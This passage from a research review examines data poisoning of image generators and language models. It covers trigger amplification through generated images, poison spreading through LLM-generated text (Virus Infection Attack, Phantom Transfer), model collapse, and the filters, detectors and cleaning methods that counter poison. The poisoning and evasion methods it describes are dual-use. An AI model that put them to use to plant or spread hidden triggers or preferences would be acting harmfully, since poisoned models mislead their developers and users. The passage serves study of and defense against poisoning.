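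*Layer of Truth* studies what it calls continual pre-training, but it doesn't simulate a series of scrapes. Each model trained on its text in a single continuous pass, and the text contained only the tested facts. A real scrape would mix a few false statements with billions of unrelated ones, and a later scrape might contain corrections.

### Repeated poisoning of one image generator

No published study appears to have updated an image generator on several poisoned scrapes in a row and measured the damage after each one. Ding and colleagues leave this case to future work because an already poisoned model starts with false links that their alignment difficulty formula doesn't include. The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* also lists poison that accumulates through sequential updates as a topic for future research.

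The closest experiments to training on successive scrapes involve systems that learn a series of tasks. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) studies poison in one task. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) assumes that part of the data for every task is poisoned. Each task usually brings new classes, while a new scrape mostly brings more images of concepts the model already knows. Old and new poison can therefore reinforce each other, and new clean images can repair old damage.

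The missing experiment would not need a huge budget. Researchers could update one generator five times, with 20 poisoned images of a concept in each update, and give a second copy all 100 in one update with the same total number of clean images. A third copy could get 20 poisoned images in the first update and none afterward. If the first copy ended up much worse than the third, the effects of the poison would have accumulated across updates. Comparing the first copy with the second would show whether spreading the poisoned images out weakens or strengthens the attack. The updates would also have to include enough clean images of the concept, because a small random sample may contain almost none, which would make the damage from any poison look permanent.

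## When a poisoned model's own images are scraped

In the cases so far, people made the poison, so the supply could grow only if more people took part or each made more. A generator could also add to the supply if later scrapes collect its poisoned images.

Whether poison multiplies this way depends largely on the amplification, which is the share of published generated images that carry the poison divided by the share of the model's training images that carried it. If the amplification is above 1, the model's published images are more heavily poisoned than the images it learned from, and if it is below 1, the model dilutes the poison.

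### How a generator amplifies a trigger

Pan, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured this for a trigger in *From Trojan Horses to Castle Walls*. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on ImageNette, a set of photos from ten ImageNet classes, with "garbage truck" as the target class. They stamped a small black and white square on some photos from the other nine classes and changed those photos' captions to "A photo of a garbage truck". They did not stamp the square on any real garbage truck photos, and they used the ordinary training procedure.

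With 10% of the photos poisoned, the team asked the model for 1,000 pictures of a garbage truck. Classifiers then checked each picture for a truck and for the square.

| | Picture shows a garbage truck | Picture shows something else |
|---|---|---|
| With the square | 19.4% | 54.0% |
| Without the square | 26.1% | 0.5% |

In total, 73.4% of the pictures carried the square. It is tempting to compare this with the 10% of photos that the team poisoned, which would make the amplification about seven. But the poisoned photos all had the same caption, so they made up far more than 10% of what the model learned about garbage trucks. If p is the poisoned share of the other classes, $N_o$ the number of photos in those classes and $N_t$ the number of real truck photos, the share of "garbage truck" photos with the square is

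$$p_t=\frac{p\,N_o}{p\,N_o+N_t}$$

If the ten classes are equal in size, this gives 0.9/1.9, or about 47%, so the amplification for this prompt is about 1.5. The table shows the same calculation for a smaller dose and for Caltech15, a second dataset with 15 classes of 200 photos each and "binoculars" as the target.

| Photos | Poisoned share | Trigger in training photos with the target caption | Trigger in generated pictures | Amplification |
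|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | 5% | 31% | 50.2% | 1.6 |
| ImageNette | 10% | 47% | 73.4% | 1.5 |
| Caltech15 | 5% | 41% | 90.4% | 2.2 |
| Caltech15 | 10% | 58% | 94.0% | 1.6 |

The amplification is small, and at high doses it has little room to grow because at most 100% of the pictures can carry the trigger.

Pictures for other prompts barely changed. With 10% poison, FID on the other ImageNette prompts was 22.88, against 22.91 for a clean model. On Caltech15 and CIFAR10, FID was slightly better with the square than without it. A developer who checked only overall quality would have missed the problem.

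Users' settings also affect how many poisoned images a model generates. Pan and colleagues found more triggers when they raised the guidance weight, which controls how strongly the generator follows the prompt. A likely reason is that guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes one prompt's training images from the rest. The mislabeled photos had little in common except the square, so the square was a reliable sign of the caption "garbage truck". On CIFAR10, a sampling method that adds more randomness produced fewer pictures with both the trigger and the wrong object.

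Placing the trigger on photos that appeared more than once in the training set made the effect slightly stronger. The share of ImageNette pictures with the square rose from 50.2% to 56.1% at the 5% dose, but only from 73.4% to 74.2% at the 10% dose.

### Amplification across all prompts

A scrape collects pictures of everything, so the relevant measure is the trigger's share of all generated pictures. If people asked the ImageNette model for each of its ten classes equally often, and only one class's prompt produced the square, about 7.3% of all its pictures would carry the square. The team poisoned 10% of the photos in nine classes, so 9% of the training photos carried it, and the amplification would be only about 0.8. At the 5% dose it would be about 1.1.

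The poison would therefore grow as a share of the collection mainly when people request the target unusually often. If the trigger is tied to one rare word, poisoned images could make up most of the pictures for that word while still shrinking as a share of the collection.

### From matching pictures to mismatched ones

The most common type of flawed picture changes with the dose. When Pan and colleagues poisoned 1% of the photos, most of the pictures with the square did show a garbage truck. At doses of about 5% and above, most showed something else. The paper gives its range of doses as 1% to 20%, but the detailed results cover only 1% to 10%.

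The team calls this a phase transition, which suggests a sharper change than it measured. On ImageNette, the share of pictures with both a truck and the square rose from 16.4% at the 5% dose to 19.4% at 10%, while the share with the square and no truck rose more, from 33.8% to 54.0%. On Caltech15, matching pictures with a trigger fell from 37.6% to 24.4%.

The difference matters for feedback because people are likely to discard mismatched pictures. If they posted only the pictures that showed a garbage truck, 42.6% of those from the model with 10% poison would carry the square, slightly less than the 47% in its training photos. On Caltech15, the same selection would leave the trigger on at least 80% of the posted pictures, compared with 58% in training, so the trigger would still be amplified.

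The original poisoned photos taught the model a false link between a caption and an object, but the posted pictures would have true captions and an odd pattern. The next model would learn to draw trucks with squares and might lose the false link.

The team also tried clean-label poison, in which the photos kept their correct captions. The generated pictures all matched their prompts, but the trigger still appeared more often than in the training data. This kind of poison seems better suited to spreading, since users get the pictures they asked for. A faint trigger would also be easier to overlook than a black and white square.

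### Classifiers trained on the generated pictures

Pan and colleagues used the first generator's images to train image classifiers, which name the object in a picture, but not to train a second generator. The attack succeeded if a classifier gave the target label to a photo with the trigger, whatever the photo showed. Besides the square, the team used a faint Hello Kitty pattern and a slight warping of the whole image as triggers.

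The table gives the attack's success rate for classifiers trained on the original poisoned photos and on the same number of generated pictures.

| Photos and trigger | 1% poison, original | 1% poison, generated | 5% poison, original | 5% poison, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette, square | 87.1% | 0.7% | 99.4% | 55.6% |
| ImageNette, Hello Kitty | 64.6% | 1.4% | 96.3% | 10.4% |
| ImageNette, warping | 95.7% | 1.7% | 99.8% | 3.4% |
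| Caltech15, square | 95.5% | 1.3% | 99.8% | 9.6% |
| Caltech15, Hello Kitty | 83.0% | 47.7% | 95.9% | 64.8% |
| Caltech15, warping | 90.0% | 29.6% | 99.8% | 52.4% |

The attack was weaker on the generated pictures in every case. The paper highlights a success rate below 2% at the 1% dose. That holds for all three triggers on ImageNette, but only for the square trigger on Caltech15.

The result fits the change in the type of flawed picture. At low doses, most pictures with the trigger also show the target object, so a classifier can learn the label from the object without relying as much on the trigger. At 5%, more of the pictures show the wrong object, and the false link between the trigger and the label returns.

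Training classifiers on the generated pictures also lowered their accuracy on clean photos, from about 99% to between 91% and 97% on ImageNette and from nearly 100% to between 87% and 91% on Caltech15. A second generator might respond differently, because it learns to draw everything in its training images, including a square that has no bearing on the label.

### Spread through generated text

The most direct test of whether poison passes from one model to the next comes from language models. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on data that was 2% poison. They then asked it ordinary questions, as developers often do to generate training text for new models, and measured how much of its text carried the poison.

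Some of the poison was meant to change the model's answers about a politician, a company or the value of the mathematical constant e. The rest planted triggers that made the model behave badly when a question contained them. Many of these attacks worked very well on the poisoned model itself. For example, one made it give the wrong value of e in 84% of tests.

Very little of the poison reached the generated text. The paper's summary gives the share of text with poison as below 0.1%, but its detailed results range from 0% to 1.10%, with most below 0.1% and all but one below 0.5%. Since the training data was 2% poison, even the highest figure corresponds to an amplification of about 0.55, and most correspond to less than 0.05.

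Liang and colleagues attribute this to what people ask. They examined about 4.3 million questions from three public training sets, and at most 0.24% of the questions in any set touched a poisoned topic. A model's false belief about one of those topics doesn't come up when the user asks for a recipe. The attacker doesn't choose the questions, so adding more poison to the first model's training data would not help the attacker much.

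The same limit should apply to images. If 0.1% of the published pictures came from prompts for dogs, poison aimed at "dog" could affect at most about 0.1% of them, however badly the model had learned the word. The limit would be somewhat higher if the poison also affected related words such as "puppy".

Liang and colleagues also designed an attack to spread through generated text, and in most versions the share of generated text containing the poison was far above the 2% in the training data. When they repeated the cycle for five generations, the success rate of ordinary poison dropped sharply after the first generation, while the special attack kept its strength. They tested only text and left images to future work.

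Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a planted preference could pass from one language model to several others through generated text that looked harmless. In most of their tests, all of the training text came from the poisoned source, whereas scraped data would mix such text with a lot of other material.

In these results, how far poison spreads through a model's outputs depends heavily on the type of poison. Ordinary attacks mostly die out, and an attacker who wants the poison to spread has to design it to do so.

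### A recurrence for the poisoned share

A simple equation shows when feedback would matter. Suppose a developer trains a new model from scratch on each scrape, and a share s of each scrape consists of pictures that the previous model generated. People made the rest, and a share r of their images is poisoned. If the previous model's training set had a poisoned share q and the amplification is a, then a share aq of its pictures carries poison. The poisoned share of the next scrape is

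$$q'=(1-s)\,r+s\,a\,q$$

This has the same form as the earlier equation for damage over successive updates, although the letters r and a now have different meanings. Each poisoned image in one scrape leads, on average, to sa poisoned images in the next. If sa is below 1, the poisoned share settles where q′ equals q:

$$q^*=\frac{(1-s)\,r}{1-s\,a}$$

Suppose 0.1% of the images made by people are poisoned and 20% of each scrape is generated. With an amplification of 3, the poisoned share starts at 0.1%, rises to 0.14%, 0.164% and 0.178% over the next three scrapes, and eventually settles at 0.2%. With an amplification of 0.01, it falls to about 0.08% and stays there, because the generated images are nearly clean and dilute the poison. None of these numbers was measured from a real scrape.

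The next table keeps r at 0.1% and varies the other two quantities.

| Generated share of each scrape | Amplification 0.01 | Amplification 1 | Amplification 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.08% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.07% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 0.06% | 0.1% | does not settle |

An amplification of exactly 1 leaves the poisoned share at the level people supply. Above 1, the poisoned share is very sensitive to the generated share as sa approaches 1. In the last cell, sa is 1.2, so the poison from earlier scrapes grows by a fifth with each scrape, even if people stop making new poison.

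The poisoned share could not grow beyond s + (1 − s)r, about 40% in this example, which it would reach only if every generated picture carried poison. If the poison affected only one prompt, growth would stop much earlier, when nearly every picture for that prompt carried it. The amplification also falls when the share grows, as it did on Caltech15 between doses of 5% and 10%.

The equation ignores the fact that real scrapes contain pictures from many models, some of them clean, and that developers filter their data. Developers may also keep old scrapes, which would slow any change. The measured amplifications for a single prompt, between 1.5 and 2.2, come from fine-tuning on small sets with at least 5% poison and may not hold at 0.1%.

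### The feedback for a single concept

The recurrence can also describe the images of a single concept, and for swapped concepts the amplification could be very large. If 2% of the "dog" images were poison and users posted every generated picture with its prompt as the caption, the 2% relation from the Nightshade study implies that at least 90% of the generated "dog" images would be poison, an amplification of about 45. If generated pictures made up 20% of the "dog" images in the next scrape, about 20% of all the "dog" images in it would be poison.

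But users would delete many of the wrong pictures. Suppose 90% of the model's "dog" pictures show cats, and people post those one hundredth as often as the correct ones. Then about 8% of the posted "dog" pictures would show cats, and the poisoned share of "dog" images in the next scrape would rise from 2% to about 3.3%. If people posted the wrong pictures one thousandth as often, the share would fall to about 1.8%. So whether the loop strengthens or weakens the poison depends on how often users post wrong pictures, which the studies described here did not measure.

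The loop would also be weaker because the generated cat lacks Nightshade's pixel changes. With the caption "dog", it is only dirty-label poison, which takes about ten times as many images to do similar damage. The loop also depends on the false caption reaching the next training set, which may not happen if the developer recaptions the images.

Damage that doesn't ruin the picture, such as the logos that Jang and colleagues planted, would spread more easily because users have less reason to delete the images.

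### Model collapse without any poison

Models can also get worse when they train on generated images that nobody has poisoned. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, using small diffusion models and 32×32-pixel images. In their basic experiment on CIFAR10, each model trained from scratch only on images the previous model had generated.

The first models produced new pictures, but after several rounds, the models could only copy images from their training sets. The team measured copying by the average distance between a generated picture and the most similar training image, which fell almost exponentially from round to round. It fell more slowly with 32,768 starting images than with smaller sets. With only 1,024, the model was already copying in the first round.

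The number of training images stayed the same throughout, so a shortage of images doesn't explain the change. But the images became less varied, with the generated ones forming many small clusters of near-identical pictures, although the overall spread of the set hardly changed. The team estimated this variety as entropy, which had a correlation of 0.91 with the logarithm of the distance to the nearest training image.

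Keeping the old images helps but may not be enough. Shi and colleagues kept the original photos and all earlier generated images and trained on a random sample of them, but the models still drifted toward copying. The test lasted fewer than ten rounds, too few to tell whether the decline levels off. The researchers they cite disagree about whether keeping old data prevents collapse or only delays it.

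Adding fresh real images to the pool didn't fully repair the damage from generated ones either. In another experiment, a model trained on 32,768 real photos had an FID of 28.0. The team then pooled those photos with 10,000 generated pictures and 10,000 fresh real photos. A second model, trained on 40,000 images chosen at random from the pool, scored 30.8, slightly worse despite its larger training set. When a selection method favored dissimilar images, the FID was 27.5. The experiment covered only one round, and the selection method can't detect false captions because it looks only at the images.

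### How fresh data limits the drift

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, worked out where this process ends if each round mixes a fixed share α of fresh real data with pictures from the previous model. They began with a model that learns its training data perfectly. Even this model drifts, because developers normally stop removing noise slightly early to avoid numerical problems. This leaves a trace of noise in every picture, which the next model learns as part of the data and adds to.

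They proved that the process converges to a single limit. In that limit, a share α of the distribution has gone through the noise once, α(1 − α) twice, α(1 − α)² three times, and so on. Older copies are noisier, but they make up a smaller share of the distribution.

The theory splits the data into components, from the coarse overall shape to fine detail. If one round multiplies a component by a factor g, the fraction left in the limit is

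$$m=\frac{\alpha g}{1-(1-\alpha)g}$$

This matches the poison recurrence's settling point, with 1 − α as the generated share and g as the amplification, except for an extra factor of g in the numerator. Here, though, g never exceeds 1, so components can fade but not grow. The fine components have the smallest g and fade most.

In a related paper, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, the same team (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studied errors in learning. When these errors are small and shrink quickly enough over the rounds, an error from $m$ rounds ago contributes to the current drift with weight $(1-\alpha)^{2m}$. If the errors don't shrink, the drift doesn't vanish.

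The table shows three consequences. The second column assumes that one round keeps 90% of a component, and the third gives the most that a repeated error of the same size can grow in any component.

| Fresh real data in each round | Component left in the limit | Maximum growth of a repeated error | Weight of an error from one round ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 1.1 times | 1% |
| 50% | 82% | 2 times | 25% |
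| 10% | 47% | 10 times | 81% |

Experiments fit the general pattern. On simulated data, the model's output stayed stable for 20 rounds with 90% fresh data, spread out noticeably with 50%, and spread out badly with 10%. In eight rounds on CIFAR10, the models lost fine detail fastest with little fresh data. That loss came from the models' learning errors, not from leftover noise, which adds grain. Fresh data reduced the drift but did not remove it.

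### Fresh data that carries poison

These results don't show that poison compounds, because the collapse experiments contained no deliberate poison. Their models lost variety and detail in all kinds of images, whereas a poisoned model can still draw detailed, varied cats when prompted for "dog".

Adding fresh data also works differently when the web is poisoned. In collapse research, fresh data is real data from the distribution the developer wants, so it moves the model back toward that distribution. Fresh images scraped from the web include new poisoned ones. Suppose a share r of the real data is poisoned. In the ideal model's limit, the poisoned and clean parts have gone through the same sequence of noisy copies, so the poisoned share is still exactly r. Repeated training makes the copies noisier but neither concentrates the poison nor removes it.

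An ideal model therefore has an amplification of 1. Real models fall above or below 1 because guidance can make a trigger more common in the generated images, while requests for other subjects can make it less common. The theory of model collapse does not predict how large these effects will be.

A developer who adds newly scraped images in each round would therefore limit the drift caused by generated images but would also add more poisoned ones. Real images from before the poisoning began would limit the drift without adding poison, but they would not teach the model about anything that appeared later.

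## Filtering, cleaning and recaptioning poisoned images

A developer who needs new images can't rely on photos from before the poisoning began, but can drop suspicious images from each scrape, undo the pixel changes or replace the captions. Most tests of these defenses used either Nightshade images or the small fine-tuning sets that style-protection tools are meant for.

### Generic filters against Nightshade

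The Nightshade paper tested defenses against its own poison on a model trained from scratch and on an update of SDXL, using 300 poisoned images per concept.

One filter used a clean model to calculate each image's training loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the added noise, and discarded the images with the highest loss. Another scored how well each image matched its caption and discarded the worst matches. Both filters' thresholds were set so that they also discarded 10% of the clean images. In the table, precision is the share of flagged images that were poison, and recall is the share of the poison that the filter caught.

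| Defense | Poison | Precision | Recall | Drop in attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop images with high training loss | Nightshade | 73% | 47% | under 5 points |
| Drop poor matches of image and caption | Dirty-label | 91% | 89% | not reported |
| Drop poor matches of image and caption | Nightshade | 63% | 47% | under 4 points |
| Write new captions | Nightshade | – | – | under 6 points |

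The precision figures would be much lower on a real scrape, because precision falls as poison becomes rarer. If 1,000 images in a million were poisoned, a filter that flags 47% of poisoned images and 10% of clean ones would discard 470 poisoned images and 99,900 clean ones, so less than half a percent of the discarded images would be poisoned. The Nightshade team also warns that clean images with high loss are often unusual ones, which help a model with rare requests.

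Matching images to captions works well on dirty-label poison because a cat image with a caption about a dog is an obvious mismatch. Nightshade's pixel changes target the generator's feature extractor. The matching model uses a different image encoder, trained for a different task, which still represents the image as a dog, so the image matches its caption. The Nightshade paper suggests that a developer could build a matching model that shares more with the generator's extractor, but does not test this.

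Developers could also watch for a sudden jump in the number of images of one concept. The team considers this unreliable because news and trends change what people post. It might still work for small updates. Three hundred extra dog pictures would stand out in an update that normally has about 100 of them, but not among 600,000.

### Why removing half the poison changes little

A filter with 47% recall leaves 159 of the 300 poisoned images in the training data. Nightshade needs only about 100 to make a concept fail most of the time, so the filter barely weakened the attack.

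The same filter would help more against a smaller dose. In the Chicago lab's later experiment with mislabeled images, cutting the dose from 100 to 50 images per concept lowered the attack's success rate from 89% to 82%, while cutting it from 50 to 25 lowered it to 58%. If most concepts in a scrape have only a few poisoned images, tests with 300 understate how much a mediocre filter helps.

For training from scratch, the poisoned share matters more than the count. The filter keeps 53% of the poison and 90% of the clean images, so it reduces a small poisoned share by about 41%, for example from 1% to about 0.59%. That lowers the damage, but the share can still rise with each scrape if the supply of poison grows. A 70% increase in the supply would cancel the benefit of the filter.

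Filters can have a larger effect on feedback through published images. In the earlier recurrence, each poisoned image led to *sa* poisoned images in the next scrape, and the poison grew by itself if *sa* was above 1. With *sa* at 1.2, a filter that reduces the share by 41% would lower the effective value to about 0.7, and the poison would level off instead of growing. A generated cat with a caption about a dog is ordinary dirty-label poison, which the matching filter catches far more often. But a generated garbage truck with a small square in the corner matches its caption, so the filter would probably let it through.

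### Filters against implosion

Ding and colleagues examined the same kinds of filters on clean-label poison, for models with many poisoned concepts. They compared the scores of clean and poisoned images but did not train new models on the filtered data.

The CLIP scores of poisoned and clean images overlapped heavily. A cutoff that removes half of the poisoned images also removes 21% of the clean ones. Applied to the 600 million pairs in LAION-Aesthetic, it would discard about 126 million clean images.

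Their heaviest attack used 20,000 poisoned images and 30,000 clean ones. Such a filter would leave 10,000 poisoned and 23,700 clean images, reducing the poisoned share only from 40% to about 30%. In their clean-label runs, 55.2% of the images were usable at a 20% poisoned share and 47.3% at 40%. The result for a model trained on the filtered set would probably fall between those figures, far below the 88.4% of a clean model.

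Ding and colleagues assessed the loss filter using alignment difficulty, their measure of how hard a training set is to learn, rather than the training loss itself. They argue that an image causes high loss if it adds a lot to this difficulty. Part of what an image adds comes from its mismatch with its caption, which the CLIP test already covers. The rest depends on how well the pair fits in with all the other pairs, which was nearly identical for clean and poisoned images. A filter that combines the two would therefore do little better than the CLIP filter alone.

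They also expect attackers to adapt, for example by choosing photos and captions that match especially well before altering the pixels. Developers could respond with a different scoring model, but if its scores for clean and poisoned images overlapped as much, filtering by them would still remove many useful images.

### Recaptioning as a defense

The Nightshade paper used BLIP, an image-captioning model, to replace every caption in the poisoned training set. The attack's success rate fell by less than 6 percentage points on both generators. BLIP usually wrote a caption about a dog for a poisoned dog photo, but the generator's feature extractor still turned the photo into the latent of a cat, so the new caption recreated the false link between the word "dog" and images of cats.

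Recaptioning should work much better against dirty-label poison, because the captioning model would describe an ordinary cat photo as a cat. It should also interrupt the feedback loop for swapped concepts, since a generated cat would lose its false caption in the next training set. The Nightshade test didn't cover either case.

Recaptioning makes an attack harder for someone who controls only the alt-text, but it does little against pixel changes aimed at the generator. Attackers can also respond by fooling the captioning model itself, as the Chicago lab did with its photo of a statue.

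### LightShed

Outside researchers got much better detection with *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, USENIX Security Symposium, 2025), a detector trained specifically on protected images. Nightshade and Glaze are free to download, so anyone can run them on clean pictures and compare the results with the originals. LightShed learns each tool's characteristic patterns from such examples.

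Martin and colleagues describe how it works. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds something from the compressed version, learns to ignore what a picture shows and to output only the protective change. For an image x, call this estimated change $\hat\delta$. The program then calculates the entropy of the estimate, which measures how varied its values are:

$$H(\hat\delta)=-\sum_v p_v\log p_v$$

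where $p_v$ is the share of the estimate with the value v. A nearly blank estimate has an entropy close to zero. If the entropy is above a threshold, the program treats the image as protected and subtracts the estimate:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta$$

This works only if the protective changes are more regular than the images they are added to, because a network could not learn to predict random noise.

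The 99.98% figure in coverage of LightShed is its true positive rate, the share of Nightshade images it detected. Its true negative rate was 100%, so it flagged none of the clean test images. Foerster and colleagues also found that a single model could recognize changes made by several tools, including Glaze.

If 0.02% of Nightshade images get through this filter, a poisoner would have to place 250,000 of them in a scrape to have 50 left. With an earlier filter's recall of 47%, 94 would be enough.

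A detector with a perfect true negative rate on 3,000 clean test images could still have a real false alarm rate as high as about 0.1%, which would mean 600,000 false alarms on LAION-Aesthetic. A developer could easily do without those images, but anyone using the detector to estimate how much poison is on the web could get a badly inflated number.

The LightShed project page describes the first step as recognizing known poisoning techniques, so the detector could miss patterns from a new tool or a large change to an old one. If the new tool is public, the detector's developer could then download it and make new examples to train on. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and only for research, but the abstract and Martin and colleagues' description give a capable developer a good idea of how to build something similar.

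Artists can't necessarily hide the pattern by adding more protection. Martin and colleagues found that applying tools one after another made the changes easier to detect. They also found that the changes made by Glaze and Nightshade line up with the strongest directions in the picture, such as its dominant edges, and aren't spread evenly over all levels of detail as random noise would be. They plan to explore less regular changes that vary across the image, which might be harder to detect.

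### Cleaning tests on small fine-tuning sets

Many studies of cleaning concern style mimicry, which uses small fine-tuning sets. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, a tool made to prevent fake personalized pictures. They did not test Nightshade.

They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected images by each of ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and generated pictures for ten prompts per artist. Five people compared each picture with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. The success rate is the share of judgments that favored the model trained on protected images, so 50% means the protection made no difference and 0% means it worked perfectly.

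The most effective cleaning method was noisy upscaling. The team added random noise to the protected image and ran it through Stable Diffusion's upscaler, a model that enlarges pictures and has learned to remove such noise. This removed most of the protective pattern along with the noise. Glaze's makers had tested a similar method that used JPEG compression instead of noise, but it worked poorly because the upscaler exaggerated the compression marks.

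Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% for each tool. It worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). Adding noise without the upscaler, or using SDXL to add and remove noise, also weakened the protection considerably. A more complicated method, which was based on IMPRESS and needed access to the model's internals, was no better. IMPRESS searches for a picture similar to the protected one that changes little when the generator compresses and decompresses it.

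Even without any cleaning, Glaze performed worse than its makers had reported. About 30% of the pictures generated after fine-tuning on Glaze-protected images beat those generated after fine-tuning on unprotected ones, while the original study implied at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues attribute this to small differences between fine-tuning scripts. This makes the protection fragile, because artists can't control how someone else will train a model on their work.

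The study had some limits. Most of the artists the team approached were reluctant to take part in research that exposes weaknesses in protective tools, so the judges were online workers without special training. The results also varied a lot between artists, and the cleaned images did worst for styles the model couldn't copy even from unprotected work.

Styborski, Lyu and colleagues compared more cleaning methods in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025). Textual inversion teaches a generator a new object by learning a vector for one new word while the rest of the model stays fixed. The team used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 101 objects with a few photos each, and altered the photos with six kinds of poison.

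The scores below, computed with the image model DINOv2, measure how closely the generated pictures resemble clean photos of the object. Higher is better. The middle column shows the attack most like Nightshade, which shifts the photo's latent toward that of an unrelated picture.

| Defense | Clean photos | Latent-shifting poison | Average of six poisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
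| Regen (adds noise and removes it with a diffusion model) | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| PDMPure (also uses a diffusion model) | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| AdvClean | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| JPEG, training only on noisier images | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Safe-Zone Training | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

JPEG compression at a low quality setting of 25 beat all three established cleaning tools. It works because much of the poison is fine detail, which JPEG discards. PDMPure did slightly better on poisoned photos than no defense, but nearly halved the score on clean ones. A developer who can't tell which images are poisoned would have to run it on the whole collection and accept that loss on the clean images.

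Regen did poorly in Styborski and colleagues' study and noisy upscaling did well in Hönig and colleagues' study, but the two studies used different poisons and measures. Styborski and colleagues ran Regen with its default settings on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hönig and colleagues found that replacing an old cleaning model with a newer one made a clear difference. One failed cleaning attempt is therefore weak evidence that a poison can survive cleaning.

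Safe-Zone Training, the team's own method, combines JPEG compression with two changes to training. It skips the steps where the image has little noise, because the poison affects those steps most. It also uses a mask to ignore the model's errors outside the object. The method brought results on poisoned photos up to the level of clean ones.

Most of this recipe doesn't transfer to base models. A generator trained from scratch has to train on images with little noise to learn fine detail. Marking the object in each image is easy when fine-tuning on five photos, but much harder for a scrape of millions of pictures with many objects. Textual inversion changes only one word's vector, so it can't corrupt how the model represents dogs in general.

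JPEG compression takes so little compute that a developer could apply it to a whole scrape. Cleaning with a diffusion model means running a large network over every image, which is easy for 18 pictures but takes a lot of compute for billions. A developer could reduce that work by using a detector to find the suspicious images and cleaning only those.

Cleaning also gets easier as general-purpose models improve. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that ordinary image-editing models can remove many kinds of protection without being specially developed for the task, and warns that later models may make these protections even less effective.

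### Replies from the Glaze and Nightshade team

The Chicago lab has responded to several of these attacks. Shan, Wu and colleagues ran the IMPRESS code and objected in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023), mainly that it had little effect for artists whose styles the base model had not already learned well. Hönig and colleagues' result for contemporary artists shows that this objection does not apply to noisy upscaling.

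In its reply to Hönig and colleagues, the Glaze team accepted part of their findings. In its own tests, noisy upscaling had a significant effect on Glaze 1.1 and some effect on version 2.0. The team mainly argues that noisy upscaling replaces many of a picture's pixels with model-generated ones, so removing more of the protection also removes more of the artist's style. Textured art, faces and high-contrast pictures are damaged most, while flat colors and smooth surfaces are easier to clean. After receiving Hönig and colleagues' code, the team acknowledged that the code produced better images than the team's own version of the attack.

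This objection is weaker for base models. A forger needs the fine detail that makes a style recognizable, but a generator still learns what a dog looks like from a cleaned photo that has lost some texture.

The team also released Glaze 2.1, with changes meant to resist noisy upscaling, after Hönig and colleagues found that version 2.0 didn't stop their methods. *GLEAN* (2024) then trained a cleaning model on images protected with version 2.1 and reported promising results. The announcement for the current version, 2.2, mentions support for newer graphics cards but not stronger protection.

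The two sides disagree about whether protection that someone can later break is worth having. The Glaze team compares its tools to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful despite needing constant updates, and expects artists to protect their pictures again when a new version comes out. Hönig and colleagues reply that updates can't help pictures someone has already downloaded, and that a false sense of security may lead artists to publish work they would otherwise hold back.

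Developers with a growing collection of scraped images have a timing advantage over people who poison images. They can run an improved detector on every image they have stored, including those from old scrapes, but an improved version of Nightshade affects only images published afterward. Better detection cleans the data for the next model, though it can't repair one that has already learned from the poison.

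The lab also defends Nightshade on the grounds that its purpose is to deter scraping. If a developer detects a poisoned image and drops it, the image still stays out of training, as the artist wanted. By that standard, a developer's use of a detector with 99.98% recall would be a partial success for artists.

The argument fails if the developer cleans the image and trains on it anyway. LightShed is designed to clean images for this purpose, and Foerster told the University of Cambridge that creatives "are still at risk". A developer with billions of images might find it simpler to drop the few that a detector flags than to check whether cleaning worked. Cleaned images would be more valuable for rare subjects or a sought-after style.

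### New feature extractors and old poison

Poison can also lose its effect without any filter, if a developer changes the part of the model that it was made to fool. Nightshade optimizes its pixel change δ against one extractor, and a new extractor F′ has different weaknesses. If F′ treats δ as a small visual flaw, then

$$F'(x+\delta)\approx F'(x)$$

and the generator receives the latent of a dog along with a caption about a dog. The poisoned photo becomes an ordinary training image.

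The best direct evidence comes from Lee and colleagues, who made Nightshade mostly fail by training an extractor specifically to resist pixel changes. It is unclear whether an extractor that a company adopts for other reasons, such as sharper pictures, would have the same effect.

Nightshade's own transfer tests suggest the opposite, since poison made for one generator still worked more than 72% of the time on others. This may partly be because the models were similar. According to Ding and colleagues, the Stable Diffusion 2 models kept the encoder of the first versions and changed only the decoder, while SDXL retrained the same design on better images. If two generators share an encoder, a poisoned photo has the same latent in both. None of the studies above trained a 2025 or 2026 generator on Nightshade images made for these older extractors.

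A new extractor gives no protection against mislabeled photos or planted logos, which don't depend on fooling one.

It could make some damage worse. In Ding and colleagues' many-concept experiments, Stable Diffusion 2.1 lost far more usable images to dirty-label poison than Stable Diffusion 1.5 did at every dose. The team suspects that version 2.1's retuned decoder is the cause. SDXL, which has a retrained encoder and decoder, lost more than Stable Diffusion 1.5 when 100 concepts were poisoned but fewer when 250 or 500 were.

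A developer can't swap the extractor in an existing generator and simply continue training, because the generator has learned to work with the old latents. Developers therefore usually change the extractor when they train a new model from scratch. If the new extractor is public, artists can make new poison for it. Otherwise, they have to use a similar public one and hope the poison transfers.

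## What has been observed on the web and in deployed models

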